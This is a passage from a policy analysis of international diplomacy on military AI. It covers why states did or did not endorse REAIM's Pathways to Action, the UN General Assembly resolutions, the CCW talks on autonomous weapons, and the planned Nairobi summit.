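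The most detailed reasons for China's refusal come from Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily journalist, in an article summarised by Geopolitechs. Jin argues that phrases such as "responsible use" are vague, that the framework could lock in Western technological dominance, and that China needs room to develop military AI while it catches up. He adds that nobody could verify compliance, and that both the United States and China saw the declaration as incomplete and too weak to be worth signing.

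These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a text without practical force would not restrict China's developers much. The complaints about vagueness and verification also apply to the Call to Action, which China endorsed even though it was less specific than its successors and had no means of enforcement. Jin may know how officials in Beijing see the matter, but his article is commentary and does not establish the government's reasons.

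In November 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed outside REAIM that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) the same week. If Bessent's account is right, the general idea of human involvement was probably not what kept either government from endorsing the summit's text. Washington may find that idea easier to accept in a bilateral understanding.

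### Russia, India and Israel

Russia did not attend the summit and voted against the 2025 UN resolution. Its absence is hard to attribute to a preference for the UN, since its opposition also weakened the outcome of the UN's November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

India is not on the list of endorsers, and no public explanation has emerged. Although India, China and the United States did not endorse the document, experts from all three countries joined the summit's panel on confidence-building measures, which are meant to reduce the risk of war. The panel included Pawan Anand, a retired Indian major general, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, according to CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026).

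Israel attended the first summit but declined to endorse the Call to Action. Ynetnews, which did not quote an official, attributed this to a fear that the commitment would disadvantage Israel against its enemies. Israel also voted against the UN resolution in 2025, and it is not on the A Coruña list.

### Explanations for the lower total

Several delegates and other attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Harjani and Liu mention fears in the preceding weeks that the United States might annex Greenland. Yet Denmark, which Greenland belongs to, endorsed the document, as did most of NATO. The explanation may fit Poland and the Baltic states better, because they border Russian territory and rely heavily on American protection, but Finland and Norway also border Russia, Ukraine is at war with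 it, and all three endorsed. None of the absent governments is reported to have given a reason. Transatlantic tension may have swayed some of them, but it is a less natural explanation for the eight or more states outside NATO that dropped out after Seoul.

Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, which advised the hosts, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The list of endorsers partly supports this. NATO members already have common principles for AI, so they had less to change, and three-quarters of them endorsed the document. A government without a policy would have had more to do, such as setting up audit trails and incident reports. It would also have had more to check before agreeing, which could be why some endorsements came weeks or months late. Iceland and Panama, which have no armies, could endorse while changing almost nothing. Much of the text is mild,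 which weakens Afina's explanation. Still, she worked with the governments concerned, and hers is probably the best single explanation of why states that are neither great powers nor close American allies stayed out.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the general problem as a "prisoner's dilemma" but did not offer this as the reason for the low number of endorsements. The description fits the United States, China and Israel reasonably well, but not Ukraine, South Korea or Pakistan, which endorsed even though they face dangerous neighbours that did not. The dilemma also existed in 2023, when the United States and China both signed up, so it can explain a fall in support only if governments felt it more strongly by 2026.

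Harjani and Liu blame the summit's delay for some of the lost momentum. This is difficult to test, because a general loss of interest would not produce a particular pattern in the list of endorsers. The attendance figures offer only modest support, since more governments would probably have stayed away if they had mainly lost interest.

Some observers think that the UN's newer discussions drew states away from REAIM. Harjani and Liu call this misleading, since the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions to complement the summits. But whatever the sponsors intended, other governments may prefer a forum in which every country has a vote. Far more states voted for the 2025 resolution than have endorsed any REAIM document, although voting for an exchange of views commits a government to much less than endorsing 21 paragraphs of measures.

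## How does the summit relate to the UN talks on military AI and autonomous weapons?

Governments discuss the military use of AI in three main forums, and REAIM is the only one outside the United Nations. The General Assembly took up military AI as a whole in 2024. A Group of Governmental Experts, made up of government delegations, has worked on autonomous weapons since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon.

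| | REAIM | General Assembly | CCW expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | All military AI | All military AI, with separate resolutions on autonomous weapons and nuclear command | Autonomous weapons only |
| Who decides | Any invited state that chooses to endorse | 193 member states | 128 states that have joined the treaty |
| How | Optional endorsement | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Companies and civil society | Take part in the summits | Can join some discussions, without a vote | Can attend, without a vote |
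| Possible result | Non-binding document | Non-binding resolutions, reports and further talks | A legal instrument |

Pathways to Action has only a loose connection to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Paragraph 3 notes the expert group's work but contains no request that endorsing states support a treaty or take a particular position in Geneva. Spain hoped the summit's conclusions would inform debates in the General Assembly, but that depended on governments raising them there.

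### The General Assembly's resolutions

Until late 2024, multilateral talks on military AI dealt only with autonomous weapons, according to UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. The Netherlands and South Korea then led resolution 79/239, in which the General Assembly recognised that armed forces use AI for much more than weapons. UNIDIR credits initiatives outside the UN with prompting this wider interest. REAIM was presumably one of them, since the same two countries had started it the year before.

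The 2024 resolution led to a report by the UN Secretary-General in June 2025, which compiled the views of states and others. A second Dutch and South Korean resolution, 80/58, arranged a meeting to discuss that report. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 along with two related texts. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives these results:

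| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/58, military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 80/57, autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same five and Belarus |
| 80/23, AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | The same five and Argentina, the Central African Republic, France and the United Kingdom |

None of the five states that opposed resolution 80/58 endorsed the summit's document, Pathways to Action. But at least 122 states voted for the resolution without endorsing the document, which suggests that opposition to discussing military AI was not the main reason so few states endorsed it.

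REAIM's supporters were divided over the nuclear resolution, in which the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. France and the United Kingdom voted against the resolution and later endorsed Pathways to Action, which doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

### The Geneva exchange of June 2026

The meeting under resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), it was the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole. Experts described systems already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran during airstrikes between February and April. Many participants worried that AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves people less time to judge them, so errors could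 kill civilians or accidentally escalate a conflict.

Participants considered responses ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to weaker options such as exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare reports that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures. The participants did not agree on a response, but most thought further talks would be useful.

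Much of the meeting was about where those talks should take place. Most states wanted a new process at the UN, and many favoured an open-ended working group, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Such a group is open to every member state and usually meets over several sessions before reporting to the General Assembly. Several governments thought it should focus on particular topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, which are also among the main subjects of Pathways to Action.

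The United States did not attend, in keeping with its opposition to a UN role in governing AI. Earlier in the year it had also opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, a body that makes recommendations by consensus. The commission could meet only informally in 2026 because of that objection.

Russia attended and said in a working paper that it could accept a dialogue on military AI if decisions required consensus and all the major powers took part. The United States refuses to take part in UN talks on the subject, so the second condition would currently rule out such a dialogue. Russia also proposed holding the talks in the Disarmament Commission. Just Security calls this suggestion perhaps mischievous, given that the United States had just stopped the commission from meeting formally.

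China supported a new UN process and accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. A Just Security commentary predicts that China will in practice be cautious about anything that would limit its own military advantages. The commentary also suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to join. It probably would, mainly because each could then block any result it disliked.

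### What the First Committee adopted in 2026

The UN calendar made it hard to decide on a new process that autumn. The First Committee met in October, but the CCW states were not due to decide the future of their expert group until November. The sponsors of the military AI resolution could create a working group without knowing what would happen to the CCW talks, or wait and risk losing momentum.

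On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The name suggests something more regular than the June exchange but short of the working group many states had wanted.

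Support for the UN's work on military AI has held up, with four more votes in favour in the First Committee than the full Assembly gave the 2025 text. The comparison is approximate because the two bodies vote separately and attendance varies. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes for the 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons, one fewer than the Assembly's total in 2025.

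### The autonomous weapons talks

The CCW talks are older and narrower than REAIM or the Assembly's work on military AI, but they are the most likely of the three to produce law. The expert group's 2023 mandate, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". This meant preparing the parts of a possible agreement without deciding whether that agreement would be binding.

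By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to begin negotiations on the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots. The group finished its work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reported this at a preparatory meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2026). The Netherlands also helped to found REAIM and co-sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

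*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that the agreed text defined lethal autonomous weapons systems. This was useful progress, since states can hardly ban or restrict a class of weapons without agreeing on what belongs to it. The article also reported that Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

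The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to make the next decision. According to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations before the conference began.

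The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He said the next stage should establish which weapons international humanitarian law already forbids and which others states could regulate.

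About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The agreement to hold UN talks left open whether the eventual rules would be binding. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to open formal negotiations to Russia. The Associated Press reported that advocacy groups also blamed Russia most, but accused the United States of resisting stronger language.

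China's position is harder to classify because it publicly favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons but abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution. In that resolution, states called on the expert group to complete its work "with a view to future negotiations". This was a mild request, so China's abstention gives some support to Just Security's view that China will avoid moving quickly.

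The result was a small step forward, because the earlier mandate covered the elements of an instrument and states have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. Decisions still require consensus, so a single state can stop the work in 2028, as it could in 2026.

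States also missed the Secretary-General's deadline for a treaty. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had called for states to conclude one by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. By November, diplomats were still arguing over whether to start negotiations.

Treaty supporters could try to move the subject to the General Assembly, where a minority can't block a majority. That is one reason several major military powers prefer to keep it in the CCW. Just Security expected Austria, which sponsors the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, to wait for the conference before deciding whether to seek a new process there. The two-year extension makes that decision awkward, because moving now could look like abandoning talks that have just received a new task, but waiting until 2028 would give the opponents more time.

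### Does REAIM help the UN talks or distract from them?

The leading advocates of a treaty are divided over REAIM. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed Pathways to Action, while Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand did not. The four endorsers evidently didn't think supporting voluntary measures would undermine their case for binding ones. None of the other three appears to have explained its decision, so it is unclear whether they stayed out because they wanted a treaty instead.

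About 100 states want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but only 45 endorsed the summit's non-binding text. At least 50 or so governments that want binding rules therefore did not endorse it. Some did not attend the summit, and others may not have thought a voluntary document worth the effort, so their absence from the list of endorsers is poor evidence that they oppose limits on military AI.

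Campaigners mainly object that voluntary principles leave governments free to continue as before. Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch want binding law on autonomous weapons, and in November they criticised the CCW conference for delaying it. Voluntary texts could prolong the delay if governments used them as proof that they were already dealing with the problem.

That danger was greater in 2023 and 2024, when the United States endorsed REAIM's documents and promoted a voluntary declaration of its own. The concern is less convincing for 2026, because the United States, Russia and Israel had not endorsed Pathways to Action and could hardly present it as their alternative to the binding rules they resisted in Geneva. They also didn't need an alternative, since the consensus rule allowed them to block binding rules.

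Harjani and Liu argue that the UN talks did not draw support away from REAIM, because the same two countries lead both. But other governments have to choose where to spend their time. Just Security warns of "process fatigue" after a series of UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. A small foreign ministry with two or three disarmament specialists might reasonably send them to the UN talks, where its vote counts.

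In Geneva, Russia criticised REAIM more harshly, calling it "destructive" and accusing a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on others. Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the organisers had not invited it to A Coruña. To that extent its complaint about exclusion is accurate, but the claim that REAIM imposes anything is much weaker, since even the states that endorse its documents can ignore them.

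Harjani makes the best case for keeping the summits. He points out that REAIM's documents had identified specific areas of agreement among states, whereas neither the Secretary-General's report nor the June exchange had. He also thinks some questions are too technical for the General Assembly, such as how AI affects military decisions and how testing could support regulation. Answering them requires engineers and officers who use the systems, and the companies that build much of the technology are often missing from multilateral talks.

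This advantage may be shrinking, since researchers and companies also took part in the June exchange. UNIDIR held a Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva over the following two days, and on 17 June it opened a permanent Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security there. If the same people can meet in Geneva every year, a travelling summit has to offer something more. Just Security suggests the summit could give developing countries better access to the technology's developers.

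REAIM's remaining advantage may be political. The United States boycotts UN talks on military AI but has not rejected REAIM in the same way. Russia takes part in the UN talks but is not invited to the summits. The CCW includes the United States, Russia and China, but it covers only autonomous weapons, and any of them can veto the outcome. No existing forum brings all three together to discuss military AI as a whole, so closing REAIM would remove one of the few multilateral settings where American officials might still discuss the subject.

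### The fourth summit in Nairobi

On 19 June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. The Nairobi summit will be the first in Africa, where only four states endorsed Pathways to Action. Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit and the African consultations, so it has more experience of the process than most possible hosts.

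Kenya will have to decide whether to seek another document for states to endorse. Harjani thinks it should stop treating this as the main purpose of the summit, and offers three alternatives:

- working groups to write guidelines on specific issues
- a permanent platform for dialogue with companies
- larger regional consultations that also help governments to build expertise

The idea of working groups comes from the American declaration of 2023, whose supporters had formed similar groups. Working groups would be a good way to fill the gaps in Pathways to Action. A group on assurance, for example, could work out what an incident report should contain or how much testing a targeting system needs before an army deploys it. Governments could then adopt that guidance without first agreeing on 21 paragraphs on other issues.

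Working groups would also spare the hosts another public count of endorsements, but outsiders would lose one of the few ways to see which governments support the process. The groups would need staff and money between summits, and Harjani and Liu had already concluded that governments were wary of paying for new bodies. A few groups with narrow tasks and fixed deadlines would be easier to sustain than a permanent platform.

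The Nairobi summit will also have to take account of the UN's new work. If the "structured dialogue" takes up general questions of responsible use, the summit will have less reason to repeat them. Technical guidelines would overlap less with the UN's work, and diplomats could present them in Geneva without asking the states that stayed out of REAIM to endorse its earlier documents.
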